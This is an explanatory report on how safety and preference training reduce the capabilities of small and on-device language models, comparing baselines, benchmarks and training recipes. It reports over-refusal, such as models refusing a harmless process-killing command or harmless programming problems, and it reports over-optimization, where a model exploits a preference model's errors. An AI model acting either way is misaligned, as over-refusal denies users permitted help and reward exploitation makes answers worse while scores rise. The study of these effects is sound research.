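# What safety and preference training costs small and on-device language models

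## What is being lost, and how it is defined

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the ability a language model loses when its developer trains it to behave well. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests, or to answer in the style people prefer, sometimes becomes worse at mathematics, factual questions or code. Researchers disagree about whether small models, the kind that fit on a phone or a laptop, lose more than large ones, partly because the size of the loss depends on the test and on which earlier model is used for comparison.

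### Small models and the limits of a phone

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those predictions. A small model has roughly one to eight billion parameters, though this range is a convention and some people set the upper limit lower. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), a developer's account of putting a small model into a word game, reserves the term for models under three billion. Apple's on-device model has about three billion. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this year's flagship phones run models of up to about four billion parameters, at 4 bits per weight.

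Memory is the first limit. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, and current phones have between 8 and 16 GB for everything they do. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces the same model to about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A running model can need much more memory than its file size suggests. *Mobile AI Factory* (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that one common inference engine, running on the graphics processor of a Galaxy S23, used a median of 2.8 times the size of the model's file. The text of the conversation also takes up memory, and in the tests of *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) on an 8 GB Galaxy S22, models with billions of parameters ran out of memory at contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

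Bigger models also drain more battery and respond more slowly, because an ordinary model has to fetch all its weights from memory for every token it writes. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, gave eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters the same short summarizing task on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. The smallest used about 50 joules per run and the largest more than 300. Models of 8 and 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds to produce at most 100 tokens, and the study puts the practical limit for a live assistant at about three billion. The Galaxy is an expensive phone, and cheaper ones can be much slower. Li and colleagues measured one 0.6-billion-parameter model at 72 tokens a second on a OnePlus 15 and 1.7 on a budget Redmi 9A.

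These limits make a lost point matter more on a phone than on a server. A company that runs its model in a data centre can recover a few points by using a larger model, but a phone developer can't do this if the current model already fills the available memory or is as slow as users will tolerate.

### How the training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. The pretrained (or base) model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is unreliable at answering questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers then use the same three methods to turn it into an assistant and to make it safe.

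Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. If some of the prompts are dangerous and their answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which people talk with a model and choose between two candidate answers at each turn. A second model, the preference model, learns from those choices to score any answer. The assistant then writes new answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

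Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a preference model, and it takes much less computing. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model.

A safety-tuned model should politely refuse to help someone build a bomb, which is the example that *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses to explain harmlessness. A model that also refuses to give the command for killing a frozen Python process, apparently because of the word "kill", is over-refusing. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem in their early RLHF models, which told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. According to them, "I can't answer that" is enough to score well on a harmful prompt, and a model learns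 it more easily than it learns to be helpful. Their data made the problem worse because workers had picked the more harmful of two answers to harmful prompts, so the model learned from the comparisons what to avoid but very little about what a good answer would look like.

### Before and after

Capability cost puts a number on the loss, for a stated benchmark:

capability cost = score before training − score after training

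In this report, a positive number is a loss and a negative number is an improvement. Papers differ in both sign and unit. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so a loss there is negative. A drop in score from 80% to 72% is 8 percentage points, or 10 percent of the original score, and authors write "%" for both.

The harder problem is choosing which earlier model to use as the baseline. Comparing a finished assistant with its pretrained model measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares 120 such pairs on how well they predict human choices in games, and cites earlier work in which pretrained models scored higher on reasoning tests. But instruction training can raise a model's scores by teaching it to answer in the expected form, and that gain can hide a loss caused by the safety data.

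A helpful-only model is a closer match for comparison. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes two kinds of RLHF model, one trained only on comparisons about helpfulness and one trained on comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Comparing the two nearly isolates what a model loses through safety training. Outsiders can seldom do this because developers rarely release the helpful-only version, so academic groups tend to start from a published instruct model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its baselines. Meta and Alibaba had already put these models through preference training, so the comparison can only measure what is lost in the extra round.

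For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, a third baseline is the model just before its safety tuning. Losses measured against this baseline can be large. In *Safety Tax* (2025), average reasoning accuracy fell by 7.09% after tuning on SafeChain, a dataset whose examples contain reasoning about harmful requests, and by 30.91% after tuning on DirectRefusal, whose examples are immediate refusals. Such losses are probably large in part because reasoning training has just raised scores on the same tests, so there is more to lose.

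An invented example shows how much the baselines can differ. A three-billion-parameter model scores 52 on a mathematics test after pretraining. Training on helpfulness alone raises its score to 66, while training on both helpfulness and harmlessness raises it only to 63. The developer then adds reasoning training to the second version, which raises its score to 81, and a final round of safety tuning lowers it to 74.

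| Comparison | Before | After | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained against helpful-and-harmless instruct model | 52 | 63 | −11 |
| Helpful-only against helpful-and-harmless instruct model | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| Reasoning model before against after safety tuning | 81 | 74 | 7 |

All three rows are correct. A researcher who had only the first row would report a gain, and one who had only the last would report a substantial loss, even though the finished model still scores 22 points higher than the pretrained one. Two studies that seem to disagree about small models may have reported different rows.

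### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public benchmarks.

| Test | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 school, university and professional subjects | Multiple choice, four options |
| MMLU-Pro | The same, with harder questions and more reasoning | Multiple choice, up to ten options |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | Match on the final number |
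| MATH-500 | 500 problems from mathematics competitions | Match on the final answer |
| AIME | An American contest for strong high-school students | Match on a whole number, 15 questions per paper |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice, four options |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | Automatic tests of the code |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as a word limit | Rule-based checks |

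The measured loss can depend as much on the choice of test as on the baseline. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) turned up the strength of an alignment adapter, a small added module, from 0 to 2.0 on two models of similar size. On Qwen2.5-7B, the GSM8K score fell from 82.22 to 65.50, a drop of nearly 17 points, while MMLU fell by only about 2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered GSM8K by about 2 points and did not lower MMLU. The paper describes the overall decrease as slight, which is fair for three of these four results but hard to reconcile with the GSM8K drop on Qwen2.5-7B. Some groups average over tests, which could make a collapse in arithmetic look mild. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, uses the mean change over GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge (a multiple-choice knowledge test). Small differences need even more care, because random guessing scores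 about 25% on a four-option test and a single AIME question changes the score by almost seven points.

Fluency and general quality need other measures. One is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a reference text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity is hard to interpret here because preference training narrows the range of things a model will write, which can make ordinary text less probable to the model without making its own writing any worse. Bai and colleagues had a related problem when they tested for gender bias. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so the measurements were mostly noise.

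To measure a pairwise win rate, a human or AI judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Researchers often convert this to an Elo score, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. Pairwise comparisons can measure qualities that no answer key covers, but only as well as the judge can recognize them. When Askell and colleagues had contractors compare their models, the Elo scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models hardly differed. The researchers attributed this to the contractors' training and incentives, because they did not believe the two models were equally capable.

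### Lost ability, refusals and delay

Users may experience all of these as a worse model, but they need different fixes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After safety tuning, it refuses 10 and gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its capability score falls by 8 points, yet it is still right on 80% of the questions it attempts. A model that attempted all 100 and made eight more mistakes than before would get the same score. A separate count of refusals is needed to distinguish the two cases, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports one alongside its capability scores.

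Training can also leave an ability intact but hard to elicit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that training has only suppressed a skill if careful prompting or a few worked examples bring it back, and has erased it if the base model succeeds where the tuned one fails completely. The second test can't identify erasure on its own, because a suppressed skill would fail in the same way until someone tried better prompts or examples. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppressed skills, whereas a drop in scores after training can include both kinds of loss.

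None of these scores measure delay. Some safety methods have the model reason about whether a request is harmful before it answers (the first stage of *SAVeR$^2$* trains this habit), and each extra token takes noticeable time on a phone. Li and colleagues measured a four-billion-parameter model at 8 bits running at 12.6 to 13.8 tokens a second on the OnePlus 15. At that speed, 200 tokens of safety reasoning would add about 15 seconds to each answer. They would add more than 40 seconds on the older OnePlus 8 Pro, which reached at most 4.8 tokens a second. Ehsani and colleagues cite two to three seconds as the point where a delay starts to disrupt conversation. Oliveira's word game is an example of how developers respond to delay. Generating seven puzzles took over two minutes, and he ended up cutting the model's job to writing three short hints.

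### The question

The idea that small models lose more ability than large ones goes back to two papers from Anthropic. Askell and colleagues tested models with and without a long prompt of 14 exemplary conversations. On Python problems, the prompt hurt the smaller models and helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size. A prompt is a much lighter intervention than training, but four months later Bai and colleagues reported a similar pattern with RLHF. Smaller models suffered "severe 'alignment taxes'", while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on questions without worked examples and equally well on questions with them. They cautioned that their multiple-choice format favoured large models and that their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. All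 these models are now old, and only one of the seven sizes that Askell and colleagues trained, at 2.7 billion parameters, lies between one and eight billion. These papers leave open whether a current small model loses more than a large one and, if it seems to, whether the cause is its size or the way its developers trained it, or whether the measurements are too noisy to tell.

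## The view that small models pay more because they are small

One argument for a size effect is that small models may be more prone to catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns something new, training changes weights that also serve older abilities, and those abilities can get worse. Bai and colleagues cited earlier work in which larger models gained more from fine-tuning and were much less prone to forgetting, and they expected this to help explain why safety training hardly hurt their larger models. A model with one billion parameters has fewer weights, so new training may overwrite more of its older abilities. It may also be worse at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones, in which case developers have to train it harder to make it equally safe.

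### Dangerous requests and borderline ones

When Meta made the Llama 3 models, which it released in July 2024, it mixed safety examples with helpfulness examples in different proportions for supervised fine-tuning. For each mix, it measured the violation rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers in breach of the safety policy) and the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that it refuses). The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe, and it was harder to keep both of its error rates low at once.

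Meta's explanation was that larger models are better at distinguishing adversarial requests, such as how to hack voting machines, from borderline ones, such as how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. The company used different safety mixes for different model sizes, in its preference training as well.

A moderate difference in this ability can produce a large difference in over-refusal when two models are held to the same level of safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each model in effect gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmful and borderline requests form two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart in a large model and two apart in a small one. If the developer sets each threshold so that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the large model will also refuse about 9% of borderline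 ones, and the small model about 36%.

A larger share of safety data could reduce helpfulness in other ways too. If the total amount of fine-tuning stays the same, each extra safety example replaces one about code or arithmetic. If the developer adds safety examples without removing others, the model spends more training steps moving away from its starting point. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that models forgot more as RLHF raised their reward, which suggests that the extra safety training could also cause forgetting. A small model that needs more training to reach the same safety target would then forget more.

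In early work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger preference models did better on both at once and were much less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. A developer of a small model may therefore have less room for error in choosing the mix.

But Meta's comparison doesn't measure any loss of reasoning or knowledge. Its 8-billion-parameter model could refuse more borderline questions than the larger one and still solve as many mathematics problems as before its safety tuning. A larger share of safety data implies a larger loss of capability only if the additional data did some damage. The comparison is also weak evidence about the difference between models with one billion and eight billion parameters, because it compares a model at the top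 of the small range with one almost nine times its size. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Meta kept its test prompts private.

### A geometric theory of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes the idea of limited room mathematically. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. This list is a point in d-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the point in one direction might make a refusal more likely, while moving it in another might improve the model's arithmetic. Young relies on earlier evidence that roughly one direction controls refusal.

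The theory represents safety as an arrow v of length 1. Each capability also has an arrow, which points the way a small step would improve that capability fastest. Together, the capability arrows span a flat region called the capability subspace. Safety training moves the model's representations by a distance of at most B, because of the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Young defines the alignment tax rate as

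τ = |Pv|²

where Pv is the projection of v onto the capability subspace, like the shadow of a stick on the ground. A rate of 0 means that the safety arrow is at right angles to every capability, so training can make the model safer without affecting any of them. At a rate of 1 the arrow lies entirely inside the subspace, and no movement along it leaves all capabilities unchanged. With a single capability at an angle of 60 degrees to safety, the shadow is half as long as the arrow and the rate is 0.25.

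Training can avoid affecting the capabilities by using only the part of v perpendicular to the subspace. By Pythagoras, this part has length √(1 − τ), so the largest safety gain possible without reducing capabilities is B√(1 − τ).

Model size matters because of why the arrows overlap. Some overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, such as working out what a reader believes and which framing will move them. A wider model would still have this overlap. Other overlap is accidental, because a model represents more features than it has dimensions and can't put them all at right angles to each other. If an unrelated capability points in a random direction, its squared overlap with safety is 1/d on average. This is because the squares of an arrow's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special. With m′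 unrelated capabilities, the total is approximately

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

where τ₀ is the irreducible part, the overlap that comes from the tasks.

Suppose that there are 200 unrelated capabilities and no irreducible part.

| Width d | Tax rate | Safety gain at no capability cost, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.098 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 0.049 | 97.5% |
| 8,192 | 0.024 | 99% |

These are the widths of Meta's Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Going from the smallest to the largest multiplies the number of parameters by about 70 but adds only about four percentage points to the safety gain that comes with no tradeoff. The effect is modest partly because a much bigger model is only a few times wider, since the number of parameters rises roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width.

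The table assumes that training is designed to avoid disturbing any capability, which ordinary safety tuning is not. If training pushes along v, the typical shift in any one capability is 1/√d of the total movement, or about 2.2% at a width of 2,048 and 1.1% at 8,192. The shift is twice as large in the narrower model, a more noticeable size effect than the table shows, but it is still small.

Even this advantage disappears if wider models have proportionally more capabilities to protect, which seems quite possible because large models can do many things that small ones can't. With 200 unrelated capabilities at a width of 2,048 and 800 at 8,192, the rate is 0.098 in both models. Size would also matter less if a substantial part of the rate were irreducible. If τ₀ were 0.3, the free safety gain would be about 78% of the maximum in the narrowest model and 82% in the widest, and most of the shortfall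 would be unrelated to width.

Young's tax rate also differs from a drop in a benchmark score because it squares the overlap, which removes the sign. A capability that safety training would improve therefore counts the same as one it would damage. If capabilities point in random directions, training should improve about as many as it damages, and the average score would barely change. Real abilities may be more likely to get worse than better when training disturbs them, because pretraining has already tuned them, but that effect would come from larger movements than the theory covers. The m′/d term is probably best understood as how much training disturbs unrelated abilities, whether or not they get worse.

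The result also assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds, that safety is a single direction, and that inputs are average rather than adversarial. Young acknowledges that real models learn structured representations instead of scattering features at random, so the exact m′/d rate may not hold. The paper contains no experiments. It lists several earlier findings that fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence because other theories with an adjustable trade-off would fit them too. A proper test, which Young leaves to future work, would measure the tax on each task across a family of models. If the tax falls as width increases, the overlap was accidental, but if it levels off, the overlap is probably in the task itself.

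### Over-optimization

There is more direct evidence of a size effect in preference training, where a model can get worse at the very thing it is training to do. The preference model in RLHF only approximates human judgement, and an assistant that trains against it for long enough begins to exploit its mistakes. Its score goes on rising while its answers deteriorate, which is known as over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed "gold" model play the role of the human judges. True quality followed a smooth curve, which for reinforcement learning has the form

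quality = k(a − b ln k)

Here k is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. The constants a and b depend on the preference model. As k increases, quality rises to a peak and then falls.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate preference model. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same kind of comparisons with different loss functions. They used three models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it on about 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries, under seven settings for how strongly training held it to its starting point.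 GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with reference summaries.

The one-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its starting point under the same settings and showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO. But under the looser settings, the larger model usually performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

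Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, but the data contain only the first two, and people disagree about which of those is better. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the model treats those two answers equally. The model could give each a probability of 50%, or it could give each 5% and put the other 90% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training leaves the model a lot of this freedom.

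Given that freedom, small models seem to learn cruder preferences. In Rafailov and colleagues' Reddit experiment, the length of an answer predicted the model's learned preference for it much better in the one-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features. If this also applies to safety data, a small model might learn to respond to a word like "kill" where a larger one would learn to respond to what the user is asking for. That would fit Meta's experience with borderline requests, but the Reddit experiment didn't test safety data.

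A strength of the experiment is that all three models went through the same training, though the shared learning rate may not have suited them equally well. The small model was probably a worse summarizer to begin with, so only the decline from its own peak win rate counts as a loss. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about six points in either direction. GPT-4 judged summaries, the task the models had trained on, so the results don't show whether arithmetic or factual knowledge suffered.

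For RLHF, the size of the assistant may matter less than the size of the preference model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that Gao and colleagues compared two assistant sizes and found only a weak dependence on size. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. A phone developer could therefore use a large preference model, because it runs only during training and never has to fit on the phone. DPO has no separate preference model, so the small model has to learn the preferences itself. If this is right, some of the apparent disadvantage of being small is specific to DPO and similar methods.

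### One recipe from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Canale's preprint, from October 2026, also contains a new experiment on seven Qwen2.5 base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Canale corrected the models' faults with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. One fault was choosing false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test. Another was giving risky answers to questions about the model's own dispositions, such as whether it would seek power. Canale counted how many training examples each model needed to reach a fixed target, and a run succeeded only if the MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

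Larger models needed fewer examples. On the fitted curves, a model ten times larger needed about one-eleventh as many to correct false answers and about a third as many to correct risky dispositions. The smallest model met the target in only one of its six runs on these two faults, because it lost capability while training corrected them. The size view predicts this loss, but this model has only half a billion parameters.

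Much of the larger models' advantage on false answers came from starting closer to the 10% target. Before any correction, the largest model gave false answers 12% of the time and the smallest 53%. When Canale instead measured how many examples each model needed to halve its own error rate, the advantage shrank considerably and the size trend became uncertain. A third fault, agreeing with whatever view the user had stated, showed no clear trend with size.

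In a repeat with five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones again did better. But on dispositions the result depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much capability. Without it, the number of examples needed hardly changed with size. That looks more like a problem at the very bottom of the range than a difficulty that increases gradually from eight billion parameters down to one. The recipe may have contributed, because the added matrices were equivalent to 0.3% of the largest Qwen2.5 model's parameters but nearly 2% of the smallest's, so it may have altered the small model proportionally more.

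The 2-point MMLU limit only separates successful runs from failed ones, so it doesn't show which model sizes lost more among the successful runs. The three faults also differ from what ordinary safety tuning addresses, since none involved refusing a harmful request.

### What the view predicts

If small size is itself the cause, the same recipe should produce steadily larger losses as models shrink. A three-billion-parameter model should lose more than an eight-billion one, and a one-billion model more still. In Young's theory, halving the width doubles the accidental part of the tax rate if the number of unrelated capabilities stays the same.

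The recipe has to be the same across sizes because *Safety Tax* found that the choice of data alone can change the size of the loss severalfold. This rules out a simple comparison of the finished Llama 3 models, since Meta trained them on different mixes of safety data. The small models also have to start well above chance on the test. A model that starts at 27% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, can't fall much further however badly the training goes, so it would appear to lose almost nothing. On a test that avoids this problem, losses that rose and fell from one size to the next, or that appeared only in the smallest model, would be hard to explain by size alone.

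## The view that the recipe, not the size, sets the cost

Another view is that the ability a model loses in safety training depends mainly on the recipe, meaning the examples a developer trains on and how far the training moves the model's weights. If so, a bad recipe could ruin even a model with 32 billion parameters, while a phone-sized model trained with a good one could stay about as capable as before. There is evidence that large models can lose a lot of ability in safety training and that small ones can avoid losing it, which weakens the view that the loss depends on size.

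### A large loss at 32 billion parameters

*Safety Tax* gives the clearest case of a large model losing a lot. A team at Georgia Tech took three reasoning models that other groups had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the data five times.

They did this with two datasets, which differ in what the model thinks before it refuses. In DirectRefusal, every prompt, such as "Say something bad", gets the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, the thinking is long and specific to the request. When a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations, the reasoning covers why someone might want them, the relevant law and who could be harmed, and then the model declines.

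To measure safety, the team asked each model 1,000 other harmful questions, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers. These are the results for their main model, s1.1-32B:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
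| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added, so the final model did worse on all three tests than the ordinary instruct model it came from. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

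In the other two models, a larger loss in reasoning did not bring a larger gain in safety. Training LIMO-32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points without making it any safer (harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%). Training a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the same data lowered its score by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The two models have the same size and the same ancestor, so neither can explain the difference. The researchers suspect that SafeChain suited the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's examples.

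Some of the loss from DirectRefusal may also be over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained smaller reasoning models on the same data and found that the fully fine-tuned ones often refused harmless programming problems. A common version of the coding test had hidden this by starting each answer with a line introducing a Python script, which the models then continued by writing the code. These models could evidently still program to some extent. Their safety training contained only refusals, so a developer might recover part of the loss just by adding harmless requests with proper answers.

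The 32-billion-parameter results show that a bad recipe can harm even a large model. They don't refute the size view on their own, because a smaller model might have lost even more under the same training.

### Changing the weights in fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's main experiment was an attempt to keep the refusals and avoid the damage. They used DirectRefusal on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. For each weight matrix W that it changes, LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A:

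W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can use, and α is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the added matrix can respond to only one pattern in its input and push its output in only one direction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192.

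Rank-1 LoRA was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals. The 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME and the 14-billion one a little on programming. The 7-billion-parameter model, the smallest of the three, improved slightly across the tests. LoRA ran for ten passes over the data and full fine-tuning for five, so a shorter training run can't explain why the LoRA models kept their scores.

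The researchers' explanation starts from the earlier finding that roughly one direction controls refusal. If so, a safety update needs to change very little. But in the fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, the change in most layers had a stable rank (a rough count of the directions that carry a substantial part of the change) between about 40 and 100. Most of those directions were probably unnecessary for refusing, and any of them could have disturbed something that the model's reasoning relied on. The location of the change also mattered. In the same model, applying LoRA to 16 middle layers worked about as well on AIME and GPQA as applying it to all 48, but applying it to early or late layers worked clearly worse.

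Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a much simpler system, a linear model that knows an old task and then learns a new one. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly and forgets the old one completely. With LoRA, if the rank is high enough for the new task, the error on the old task is at most about

C × Δ / D

where C is the error of a model that has learned nothing, Δ is the amount by which the chosen rank exceeds what the new task needs, and D measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. Suppose that refusing needs rank 1 and a developer chooses rank 4, so that Δ is 3. An ability spread over 100 directions would suffer an error of at most 3% of C. For an ability spread over 10 directions, the limit would be 30%. LoRA should therefore protect complicated abilities better than simple ones, and the researchers think this is why it works so well for reasoning. The proof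 assumes that the two tasks depend on entirely separate parts of the input, which is unlikely to be true of safety and reasoning in a real model.

Part of LoRA's advantage may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate, 0.00005, for both methods, but developers usually train LoRA at a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. A rate that is low enough for LoRA could be too high for full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. A lower rate for full fine-tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap.

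### Smaller steps and better data

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fully fine-tuned two models at a tenth of the learning rate in *Safety Tax*. The models were Qwen3-8B and one of the models from the LoRA experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared three datasets of safety reasoning examples: SafeChain, R2D-R1 and STAR-1. They also tried reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts, with a separate reward model scoring the responses.

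The table shows the average capability loss across GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA), MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. It also shows the share of risky prompts each model refused on AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies.

| Safety training | Cost, 7B | Refused, 7B | Cost, 8B | Refused, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | – | 40% |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 3.9 | 41% | 7.8 | 43% |
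| Supervised, SafeChain | 1.8 | 25% | 3.0 | 29% |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.0 | 59% | −0.5 | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | −1.4 | 66% | −0.8 | 58% |

In Jia and colleagues' results, the choice of dataset made a bigger difference than the choice of training method. They present the results as a case for reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did come out ahead, but supervised training on STAR-1 hardly lowered average scores either. Its clearest loss was 1.7 points on GPQA-Diamond for the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who tried only R2D-R1 on Qwen3-8B would have lost almost 8 points and might have blamed the model's size. One who tried only SafeChain would have lost 3 points and ended up with a less safe model.

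The amount of training probably also matters. Jia and colleagues trained on STAR-1's roughly 1,000 examples in batches of 256, so five passes came to only about 20 updates. They limited training on the larger SafeChain and R2D-R1 datasets to a single pass because longer training substantially damaged reasoning.

SafeChain appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison with the 32-billion-parameter models. On the three tests shared by both studies, the average loss was 1.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and 7.1 for s1.1-32B. The size view predicts the opposite order. The starting models, amount of data and learning rate all differed, so the comparison can't show which was responsible, but it suggests that differences in recipe can outweigh a fourfold difference in size.

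Reinforcement learning may do less damage because the model learns from text it wrote itself. Supervised examples from another model also teach that model's way of writing, which has nothing to do with safety. To look for this effect, Jia and colleagues ran the original 7-billion-parameter model and its two STAR-1 versions through the same reasoning text. They measured how uncertain each was about the next token at words like "wait" and "hmm", where a chain of thought might change course. On AIME problems, uncertainty was 3.12 bits for the original model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised training. They concluded that supervised training makes a model explore fewer possibilities and therefore reason worse. But the supervised model showed no such loss on AIME 2024, where it scored 46.9 against the original's 46.3.

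Both of the study's safety benchmarks use only risky prompts. A model could score better on AIR-Bench by refusing more prompts of every kind, and the study does not measure false refusals, which would show whether this happened.

Models of almost the same size can also respond very differently to the same training. R2D-R1 reduced Qwen3-8B's performance twice as much as the 7-billion-parameter model's. The gap was wider in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, where the same adapter lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score by nearly 17 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by only about 2. Qwen started with a higher score, but it also lost a larger share of it, 20% against 4%. If two models of similar size can differ this much, comparing a small model from one developer with a large model from another gives very little evidence about the effect of size.

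### Steering around the conflict

A developer can also try to protect reasoning directly while the safety training is going on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. At each step they worked out two directions in which to change the weights, one that would improve safety fastest (s) and one that would improve reasoning fastest (g). If the two conflict, which means that their dot product s·g is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

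s′ = s − (s·g / |g|²) g

For example, let g be (1, 0) and s be (−0.6, 0.8). The safety step would push reasoning backwards by 0.6. The corrected step is (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to g and keeps 80% of the safety step's length. This resembles the perpendicular movement in Young's theory, although Young described a model's representations and this method works on its weights.

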